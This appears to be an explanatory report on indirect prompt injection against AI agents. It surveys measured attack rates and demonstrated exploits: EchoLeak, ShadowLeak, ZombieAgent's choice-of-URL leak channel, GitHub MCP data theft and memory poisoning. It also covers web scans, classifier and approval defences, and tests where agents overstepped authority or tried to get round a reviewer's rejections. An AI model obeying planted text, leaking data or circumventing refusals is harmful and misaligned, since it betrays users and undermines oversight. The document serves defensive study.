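| Model | Single message | Linked steps | Gradual drift |
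|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 92.2% |

Single-message attacks rarely worked on GPT-5.1, but attacks using linked steps worked about ten times as often, and gradual drift succeeded in most cases. Gemini showed the opposite pattern for drift. A model's resistance to one kind of manipulation is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

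The first two columns are not fully comparable, because the linked attacks also adapted to what the agent did. Someone who leaves a post on a forum usually cannot watch the agent and rewrite the text in time. But Jiang and colleagues found that extra steps raised the success rate more than extra rounds of rewriting, which suggests that the number of steps itself matters.

In tests, attacks in which each tool call was harmless on its own succeeded in 73% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out harmful tasks in 27% of cases when the attacker tried to persuade it over several messages, and in 73% when the attacker split the task into harmless-looking calls. The attacker in these tests was the agent's own user, so the figures don't apply directly to planted web content, but they show that a model can refuse a harmful task and still carry out its parts.

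### How plain errors accumulate

Long tasks can also go wrong without an attacker. If a task has $n$ steps, each succeeds with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is $p^n$. For 20 steps at 99% reliability, this gives

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, nearly one 20-step task in five contains at least one error. The chance that every step succeeds falls to about 61% with 50 steps and 37% with 100. To complete 20 steps without an error 95% of the time, an agent would need to be about 99.7% reliable per step.

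In real tasks, errors often share a cause, so they are not independent. For example, a badly designed website may confuse the agent on every page. Such errors tend to occur in the same runs, which leaves more runs without any error. If each of the 20 steps still succeeds 99% of the time overall, the chance that all succeed is between 80% (if no two errors ever occur in the same run) and 99% (if they always occur together). The estimate of 82% is therefore close to the worst case.

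However, the 99% figure may itself be wrong. A developer who tests each step separately gives the agent correct input every time, but in a real task the input comes from earlier steps. If the researcher's agent misreads the conference date in her mail, its flight search, booking, calendar entry and message to the organisers will all be wrong, even if it makes no other mistake.

The formula also doesn't account for agents noticing and repairing their errors. An agent that clicks the wrong link can usually go back. If it repaired half of its errors, it would complete all 20 steps correctly about 90% of the time instead of 82%. A payment or a sent message is much harder to undo, so the same error rate does more harm at those steps.

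Agents in MicroNet failed some tasks even without an attack. With no defence in place, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 failed between 9% and 12% of the ordinary tasks. The two Claude Opus models failed more often, partly because safety filters blocked their responses to attached login details or phishing messages. These rates cover whole tasks, so they don't show how reliable the individual steps were.

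Two agents' errors are especially unlikely to be independent when someone causes them on purpose. Suppose a second agent checks the first, and each misses one false fact in ten. If their errors were independent, both would miss only one in a hundred. But if both use the same model and read the same forum post, whatever deceives the first will probably deceive the second, and both could still miss nearly one in ten.

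## What has happened in real products?

Most of the success rates so far come from mock websites, invented users or test software. Researchers have also attacked products in use at the time, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini. These attacks are the best-documented evidence, and in several cases the vendor confirmed the flaw by fixing it. Scans of the public web have found text planted for agents, but they rarely show whether an agent obeyed it. Very little harm to users has been publicly confirmed.

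### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

| Flaw | Source | Sink | User's part | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Emails, files and chats that Copilot can search | A web address on the attacker's server | Nothing beyond ordinary use | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| GitHub connector | Private code projects | A public proposal to change code | Asks the agent to look at public bug reports, with its actions approved | Published 26 May 2025 | GitHub cannot fix it alone |
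| ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT | Gmail | A web address on the attacker's server | Asks for research on the day's emails | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 |
| ZombieAgent, in ChatGPT | Gmail, other connected services and saved memories | Web addresses on the attacker's server | Asks for anything involving Gmail, or shares a file | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| Gemini calendar invitation | Private meetings | A new calendar event | Asks about her schedule | Before publication in January 2026 | Before publication in January 2026 |
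| Forged click in Claude for Chrome | Gmail, Google Docs and Google Calendar | None demonstrated | Has another extension installed, and approves the task unless approvals are off | 21 May 2026 | Not by 14 July 2026 |

The demonstrations on ChatGPT Atlas and ServiceNow belong here too, although neither company accepted that it had a flaw to fix.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a company's work by searching for relevant passages and adding them to the model's context. According to the United Nations University, it can draw on emails, OneDrive and SharePoint files, and Teams conversations. Researchers at Aim Labs showed that an email from a stranger could enter the context in the same way. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the email got past several protections, including a classifier that looks for planted instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*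 gives the dates of the report and the patch.

EchoLeak became known as the first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. Willison (2025) describes it as a variant of a familiar attack in which the agent puts private data into a link's address. If the address belongs to an image, the data can leave without a click. Radware, a security company that later attacked ChatGPT, lists EchoLeak in *ShadowLeak* among the leaks that happen when the user's screen displays the attacker's content.

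The GitHub theft needed no flaw in any one program. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers connected Claude Desktop to a GitHub account with one public project and several private ones. They planted instructions for Claude in a bug report on the public project, where anyone can file one. When the user asked Claude to look at the open reports, it read the private projects and published what it found in a proposed change to the public one. The published details included the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

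Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each action by default, so this attack relies on a user who has chosen "Always Allow" or who approves actions without reading them. Invariant Labs stresses that the connector's code was sound and that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its servers, so there is no date on which the flaw was fixed.

The security company Miggo described a similar theft through Google's Gemini in January 2026. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with planted text in its description. When the user later asked Gemini about her schedule, it wrote a summary of her private meetings into a new event. The attacker could read that event under many companies' calendar settings. The data stayed within one service, the calendar, as it did in Trail of Bits' Instagram test.

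### How closing one exit left another open

The ShadowLeak attack used Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. The attacker sends an email with instructions that the user may not be able to see, for instance in white text on a white background. The user then asks ChatGPT to research that day's emails. ChatGPT reads the attacker's email along with a real one from the personnel department, takes an employee's name and home address from the real one, and opens a web address that contains them. The Lisbon researcher's request, "The dates are in my mail", would also lead an agent to read the user's inbox.

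Radware's first attempts failed because ChatGPT recognised plain requests for the data as malicious and refused them. In the version that worked, Radware presented the attacker's server as an official service, claimed that the agent had permission, and told it to disguise the data before sending it. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests of this version, but only after a long search for wording that worked on one product, so the rate does not show how an average attacker's first attempt would fare.

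In ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's own servers, so the victim's employer had nothing to inspect, whereas in EchoLeak it left through the user's software, where a company's network equipment might notice the request.

OpenAI responded by requiring ChatGPT to open web addresses exactly as it received them, without adding anything. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the researchers got around this rule by supplying a set of complete addresses in advance. ChatGPT then spelled out the data by opening some of them in a particular order, without altering any.

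The rule controlled what an address contained, but the agent's choice of address now conveyed the information. If an attacker offers $k$ addresses and can see which one the agent opens, each visit can convey up to $\log_2 k$ bits. Two addresses are enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the researcher has a hospital appointment that week. Any action that an outsider can observe and that the agent can choose based on private data could leak information in the same way, and a list of forbidden address formats will not cover all such actions.

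A second restriction failed in a similar way. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, which should have prevented an email from planting anything in memory. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards, and a file the user shared could change the memory. Radware used such a file to save a memory telling ChatGPT to open the attacker's email and follow its instructions before answering any message. The theft then continued in new chats. In another test, ChatGPT sent addresses from the user's inbox to the attacker's server, which emailed the same planted text to each of them.

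Radware reported ZombieAgent 23 days after OpenAI marked ShadowLeak as resolved. Bugcrowd, the platform that handled the report, reproduced the attack on 30 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it eleven weeks later. Radware gives the date of the fix but does not describe it, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI blocked only this attack or the wider class of similar attacks.

In May 2026, the security company LayerX disclosed ClaudeBleed, a flaw in Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome. Any other extension that could run a script on Anthropic's site claude.ai could give Claude for Chrome instructions. aicentral reports in *Open Sesame!* that a test extension could get Claude to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider. Anthropic added approval prompts on 6 May, and LayerX got past them within three hours.

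Anthropic also limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, so they could no longer supply their own text. Three of the nine read the user's mail, latest document and calendar. Manifold Security found that another extension could still start the tasks, because Claude for Chrome did not check whether a click came from a person or a script. The Hacker News (2026) examined the 7 July version and confirmed that the flaw was still there. Anthropic had closed Manifold's report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed.

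In the default mode, the user still has to approve the forged task, but if "Act without asking" is on, the task runs without approval. Manifold classifies the flaw as indirect prompt injection, which seems a stretch because the prompt is Anthropic's own and nobody has to deceive the model. The attack worked with every model Manifold tried. Manifold demonstrated triggering the task, but not getting the mailbox's contents to an attacker.

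### July and August 2026

The forged click was one of several findings that appeared within a few weeks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists it first of four, under the headline that four teams "just broke AI agents four ways in ten days". The other three, summarised in Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026), concern false memories, poisoned training examples and changes to connectors. They differ considerably as evidence about products.

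The memory attack was demonstrated on real software in a laboratory. *AgentLAB* had already shown that false notes in an agent's memory can change its later behavior. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) sets a stricter test. A single email must get the agent to save a false note, the agent's reply must not mention the note, and the note must affect a later conversation. According to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026), the attack met all three conditions in 87.5% of background runs on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, with the model GPT-5.4. The rate was 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's developer kit and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

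The researchers used 56 test cases and trained a model to write the emails. Blunt requests to save something secretly mostly failed. Every run began with the email already in the inbox, so the success rates don't account for spam filters or checks on the sender. The rates also favour the attacker because an agent working in the background often sends no message in which the user might notice something odd. Success was generally lower when the user could see the reply.

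For *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June and found that 931 of them, or 37%, changed. Twenty-one read-only connectors gained tools to create, edit or delete content, and Slack's connector went from 14 tools to 32. A user who connects a read-only calendar tool in May may therefore have one in June that can send invitations, which would supply the missing element of Willison's trifecta. Most of these changes are probably ordinary product development. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors them, and it reports no case of anyone exploiting one.

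Zenity, another security company, presented a broader set of attacks at the Black Hat conference in August. It had found more than 20 problems in browser agents from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes an attack in which the researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden text on the sign-up page sent the agent to the user's open WhatsApp session, where it invited every contact to sign up too.

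In another test, as at ServiceNow, a second agent completed an action that the first could not. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's own shopping assistant to complete it, and the assistant did so without any planted text.

SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that Google patched everything Zenity had found in its product, while the other four companies could not reproduce some of the flaws, did not think them worth fixing or had seen them before. Perplexity did fix the most serious one, which let a calendar invitation take over the user's computer through Comet. SC Media judged that Chrome with Gemini held up best, but Gulf News reports that the researchers considered Atlas the best protected, so the demonstrations hardly support a ranking. OpenAI had by then announced it was withdrawing Atlas, but it kept browsing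 features in other products.

### Planted text on the open web

A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but not whether anyone else is trying it. In April 2026, Google reported on a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Software first selected pages with typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Gemini then classified each passage by its purpose and by whether it was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results. This filtering was necessary because most of the phrase matches were articles about prompt injection.

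Many of the remaining passages were pranks, like an instruction to change the agent's tone. Some website owners wanted agents to add context to their summaries, recommend their business or stay off their sites. One page led agents to another that never finished loading. Google classed attempts to steal data or delete files as malicious. It found only a few attempts at data theft, which looked like experiments by individual site owners. It found little use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

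The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so this could mean a rise from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google also does not say whether it corrected for differences in size between the monthly archives. The growth is some evidence of rising interest, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely a user is to encounter such a page.

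The method can miss attacks that matter for agents with access to accounts. A search for known phrases misses unusual wording and any false data that contains no instruction. Common Crawl also excludes pages behind a login, private email and most social media. The search would therefore miss attacks delivered by private email, as EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent were.

Forcepoint, a security company, published a smaller study the same week, based on pages its systems had flagged for similar phrases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten examples. One asked for a secret access key, one tried to delete files, and one contained complete instructions for paying $5,000 through PayPal. Forcepoint's researcher inferred from the exact amount and steps that the author meant the payment instructions for immediate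 use. That inference is reasonable, though no payment is on record.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compares the two studies and notes that neither found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint did see the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some of the people writing the injections share tools.

SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a more purposeful example, which the security company Zscaler had found by July. It was a website for a supposed programming library, designed to rank well in developers' searches. Text outside the visible part of the page contained instructions for agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency, along with the code for the transfer. Zscaler traced the site's author to ten code repositories linked to similar websites.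 When it tested the page on an agent with a payment tool, four of 26 models paid: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

### Criminal tools and forums

In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to plant instructions for AI agents. Developing a tool does not mean it has been used successfully, and the available counts measure activity around such tools more than they measure attacks.

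Bitsight, which monitors criminal forums, found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol rose by 67% across 16 forums from February to August 2026, as Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports. All discussion of AI rose by 45%. But the count includes mentions by both criminals who want to attack other people's agents and those who want an agent of their own. The most developed product described, a scanner that runs on stolen access keys, is for the second group. Its seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 computers, which Bitsight could not verify.

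The antivirus company ESET examined 900,000 "skills", small add-ons that give an agent new abilities, in public collections. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the number ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026. The higher figure is roughly one in 300 of the skills examined. Some of the increase may reflect growth in the collections themselves, and the figures do not measure how many people installed a malicious skill.

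These add-ons pose a different danger from a post on the Lisbon forum because the user has to install them. The attacker's instructions or code then become part of the agent's own tools. Some add-ons take little skill to make convincing. Bitsight describes a campaign with about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers to spread ordinary malware.

### Confirmed harm to users

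Most of the flaws above are known to have affected only test accounts. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that anyone exploited EchoLeak maliciously. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* cites Microsoft's statement that attackers did not obtain sensitive user data. Invariant Labs and Radware describe demonstrations and name no victims.

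OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, states that data had already been stolen before OpenAI fixed the vulnerability. The entry carries a notice that AI generated the text. Radware's own account mentions no such thefts, so the entry probably misreports the demonstrations as real attacks. It should not count as a confirmed case.

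The cryptocurrency site comes closer, but there is no proof that an agent paid. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount that the page requested. The page also asked human visitors for money, so even a matching payment could have come from a person. Bitsight mentions a forum member who used a browser agent to break into a company's Notion account. In that case the intruder was using the agent, not manipulating someone else's, and the claim comes from a criminal's post.

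As of October 2026, public evidence shows that attacks have worked on widely used products and that live web pages attempt them, but almost none of it links planted text to a particular user's loss.

### Why the record is hard to read

Security companies usually publish only the attacks that work, though Radware was unusually open about its failed attempts. Radware, Invariant Labs, PromptArmor and Zenity also sell protection against the problems they describe. Their demonstrations can still be sound, and vendors' fixes confirm several of them. The bias is in which results get published, so a growing list of flaws may partly reflect more people looking for them.

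Vendors hold the evidence that could establish how often attacks succeed. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's systems sent the request to the attacker's server, so OpenAI's logs are the obvious place to look for earlier thefts. Microsoft was likewise best placed to check whether anyone had used EchoLeak. But vendors have a stake in the result, and outsiders cannot repeat their checks.

These thefts are also easy to miss because the agent's log can look normal and the stolen booking code still works. If a criminal later uses the victim's data, she has little reason to connect the crime to a question she asked her assistant weeks earlier.

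The absence of publicly known thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. Suppose, for illustration, that each theft has a 1% chance of becoming public. If the chances are independent, the formula for error-free steps gives a probability of $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ that 100 thefts all stay hidden. For 1,000 thefts the probability is about 0.00004, so the absence of known cases would be strong evidence against a number that large. However, thefts by one method tend to come to light together, because a vendor that finds the first can search its logs for the rest. If 1,000 thefts could only come to light together, there would be a 99% chance that all of them stayed hidden.

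## Can trained models and user approvals stop these attacks?

Nearly every theft and forged action described so far depends on a model following instructions in text that a stranger wrote, or treating that text as true. Developers try to prevent this by training models to ignore such text and by screening pages for it. Many products also ask the user to approve risky steps. These defences stop most attacks in tests, and newer models do much better on the same tests, but none of the defences guarantees that a particular attack will fail.

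### Training a model to ignore planted text

A model learns to resist injection through practice:

1. The developer gives it a task, such as summarising an inbox, and plants an instruction in one of the emails.
2. The model attempts the task.
3. A scoring program rewards it for completing the user's task and penalises it for following the planted text.
4. The developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

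The reward has to cover both parts. A model that earned it only for ignoring planted text could learn to ignore emails altogether.

Training the model also requires a steady supply of new attacks, and people write them slowly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model trained to produce attacks automatically, so that the company can find weaknesses before releasing a product. OpenAI then trains its main models to withstand these attacks. It also teaches them an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text that the agent finds on a page or in an email has no authority of its own.

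Let $I$ be the agent's instructions, $D$ the data it has read and $a$ a possible next action. The model computes $P(a \mid I, D)$, the probability of the action given everything in its context. Training lowers the probability of the attacker's action in contexts like those the model has practised on, but no rule in the calculation sets it to zero when the request comes from $D$.

A blanket rule against following instructions in data would not work either. The conference organisers' letter may say, "Please reply with your arrival time," and the researcher wants her agent to do that. The planted forum reply also asks for travel details, phrased in much the same way. To treat the two requests differently, the agent has to work out who is asking and what the researcher would want, and it can get this wrong.

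### Classifiers that screen what the agent reads

An injection classifier is a separate model that reads a page, email or tool result and estimates how likely it is to contain a planted instruction. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software can remove the passage, warn the agent or stop the task. The classifier has no access to the user's accounts, so an attacker who fools it must also fool the agent to do any harm.

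Setting a classifier's threshold is difficult because attacks are rare. Suppose that one page in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and that the classifier catches 95% of those pages while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the clean ones. Among a million pages, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so 98% of its alarms are false. A stricter threshold would catch more attacks but interrupt ordinary tasks more often.

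The basic problem with classifiers, as with the model, is that they have to recognise an attack from its wording. EchoLeak got past a classifier with an email that did not look like an attack. Classifiers are also poorly suited to catching false data, because it contains no instruction to detect.

They can still help considerably. Anthropic tested browser agents against a program that adapted its attacks and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The percentages are shares of all attacks that the agent encountered:

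| Model | Model alone | With older safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

For each model, the improved safeguards stopped at least 80% of the attacks that had worked without safeguards, while the older safeguards had made little difference. The table covers models from 2025, so it is a better guide to the effect of the safeguards than to current attack rates.

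### What the 2026 tests found

Developers publish the results of prompt-injection tests in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks in an internal test using GPT-Red, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so the test may be less informative about unfamiliar kinds of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

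An outside test gave a higher figure, partly because it allowed more attempts. Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI systems, took 1,810 attacks from competitions in early 2026. The attacks covered coding, using tools and operating a computer through its screen. With its safeguards on, Astra failed at least once within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for Sol. The attacks predate Astra's release, so their writers had not adapted them to it.

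Astra also did well in a setting similar to the Lisbon forum. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, where posts encouraged them to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never carried out the improper requests. This result is stronger evidence because OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, but the test covers only one kind of board.

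*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results for Claude models from another version of Gray Swan's test. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. In a separate browser test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The Decoder describes this near-immunity for Opus 5 running in Anthropic's own software, so an agent that another company builds around the same model may not be as resistant.

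Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test reported. It also states that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic tested the model's behaviour in coding and computer use without the extra safeguards in its products.

The Gray Swan figures for Astra and Opus 5 are not a sound basis for ranking the two models, even though both tests allowed 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure was 27.0% in OpenAI's results and 20.0% in Anthropic's. The same model can evidently get different figures depending on which attacks the testers select and how they set the model up.

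Gray Swan now also runs its own tests on many models and publishes the results in a tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted injection best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks in 2.3% of cases, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, did worst, at 94.3%. Users who choose an agent for its price or features may therefore get a model with almost no resistance to injection.

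Resistance to these attacks also varies by task. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the small Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, it was less resistant than the larger models, and most of its remaining weakness was in operating a computer through its graphical interface. Most of these tests left out the production safeguards.

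### Attackers who adapt

When one text fails, an adaptive attacker uses that failure to write another. Radware did this by hand when ChatGPT refused its first emails. A defence can look excellent against a fixed set of attacks only because nobody has yet tried to beat it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts by the user to make a model break its own rules. As the title suggests, the developer has to release a defence first, and the attacker can then study it for as long as he likes.

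Since then, developers have started using this kind of attacker themselves. OpenAI uses an automated one in training, and Anthropic's browser test gave such an attacker 100 attempts per environment. The resulting models are harder to fool. But attackers outside the laboratory still act after the model has been trained, and they may use a method that the training did not include. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, warns in iAfrica's report that attackers now write long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve the problem.

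### What a 1% success rate means over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 100$, this gives $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. An attacker who fails 99% of the time would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. Targets differ, for instance. Suppose that one target in 100 always falls for the attack and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each, the attacker has succeeded against only 1% of them. Measured results show this effect:

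| Model and test | First attempt | Later result | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| The same test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat. If attempts were independent, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 would have reached about 79% after only eight tries. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without safeguards, so a single rate for "Claude Opus 4.6" would mean little.

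Attackers who learn from failed attempts are more likely to succeed eventually. If the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure raises the next attempt's chance by 0.1 percentage points, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is over 99%, compared with 63% if the chance stays at 1%.

An attacker who posts on the Lisbon forum may get only one try at the researcher, but he can practise on his own account with the same product, where neither she nor the forum will see his failures. Once he has a text that works, he can use it on everyone who runs that product. Attacks on these users also tend to succeed or fail together. If a post has a 1% chance of working, and the model reacts in the same way for everyone, there is a 99% chance that it works on no reader's agent and a 1% chance that it works on all of them.

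### What a person can judge in the middle of a task

An approval prompt interrupts the agent and asks the user whether it may go ahead. It brings back the person whose presence websites have long assumed, but she sees only what the prompt displays. The researcher's agent might ask her about these steps:

| Prompt | What she can judge | What she cannot tell from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Post this question?", with the full text | That the text contains her booking code | Whether strangers could identify her from the remaining details |
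| "Pay 390 euros for this flight?" | The price and the dates | Whether the site will add fees or a false post influenced the choice |
| "Use the travel desk's address as the booking contact?" | That a conference might well have a travel desk | That the address came from a stranger's post |
| "Click this button?" | Very little | That the button says "Buy Now" |

The first prompt could prevent the theft of the booking code if she reads it. The last prompt resembles the one Claude in Chrome displayed in the forged-button attack. A prompt is most useful when the software takes the details from the action itself. If the agent writes the description and has been deceived, the description will contain the same mistake.

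The origin of a detail usually reveals an attack, but most approval prompts leave it out. To check the travel desk's address, the researcher would have to find the post, see who wrote it and perhaps contact the organisers, which would take at least as long as booking the flight herself.

### Warning fatigue and supervision

People who see many warnings, nearly all of them false alarms, tend to stop reading them, which is known as warning fatigue. If an agent asks for approval ten times per errand and one errand in 100 contains an attack with a single harmful step, the user sees 999 harmless prompts for each harmful one. A user who approves every prompt without reading it saves time and is almost always right.

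A related problem in research on automation is complacency, in which people monitor a machine less closely because it usually works. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on the design of approvals, draws on Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 article about complacency and bias in the use of automation. The problem is worse with agents, because a better agent gives its user even fewer reasons to check what it does.

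In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, several participants said they did not always read an agent's reasoning closely because there was too much information or reading it took too much time or attention. One felt that following the reasoning too closely turned him from "a user benefiting from AI" into "more of a maintainer of AI". Participants' attention varied with the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Another participant had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

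Careful checking can fail too. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent that sometimes worked correctly, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced a silent defect, an error not obvious from the output. The study recorded participants' gaze, actions, physiological signals and own reports. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks, some did not run a test that would have exposed the problem, and some saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

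The study involved programming errors rather than planted instructions, and a traveller may be better at judging a flight than a programmer is at judging unfamiliar code. However, those errors were not designed to persuade anyone, while an attacker can choose an action that will look right to the person approving it.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers start supervising their agents while configuring them and planning the work, and later verify the results. The researcher could likewise do some of her checking before the task starts, when she can decide calmly what the agent may buy. A prompt in the middle of the errand gives her much less time and information.

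### A few confirmations in the right places

Defenders of approvals can respond to concerns about warning fatigue by proposing fewer prompts. Prompting only before payments and public posts would interrupt the Lisbon errand perhaps two or three times. The user knows what she meant to spend, so even a quick look could stop an expensive mistake.

OpenAI found some evidence for this when it tested agents on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. It ran the tests with and without a "confirmation policy", which tells the agent when to stop and ask the user. The table shows how often the agents caused outcomes the user had not authorised.

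| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy prevented about four fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions but less than two fifths of its data leaks. It reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions by about a third but did not reduce its data leaks. This is likely because a purchase is a distinct event, while private data can leak in a message that the user asked the agent to send. Confirmations therefore seem to protect money better than they protect confidentiality. The test does not measure how carefully real users would answer the confirmation requests.

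The policy is also only an instruction to the model. An agent that mistakes "Buy Now" for "Read more" has no reason to ask about a payment. Software can enforce a confirmation more easily for a connector, because a payment is a separate function that the software can hold until the user approves. In a browser, a payment may look to the software like any other click.

Refusals also need enforcement, because an agent may treat one as an obstacle to completing its task. OpenAI's Codex coding tool uses a second model to review risky commands, and OpenAI tested what agents did right after this model rejected an action. Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error in the work environment, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI ran these tests without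 its other safeguards, and the stakes were mostly low.

A second model can also take over some of the approvals, as Codex's reviewer and Chrome's action critic do. It does not get tired as users do, but the same planted text may manipulate both models.

Approvals might also work better if they covered a whole sequence of actions. The title of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* fits the stolen voucher example, since the researcher might approve both the new contact address and the cancellation. A prompt such as "Cancel the flight and send a 390-euro voucher to an address from a forum post?" would give her a real chance to stop the theft. But the software would have to identify where the address came from to display that prompt.

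### Using the defences together

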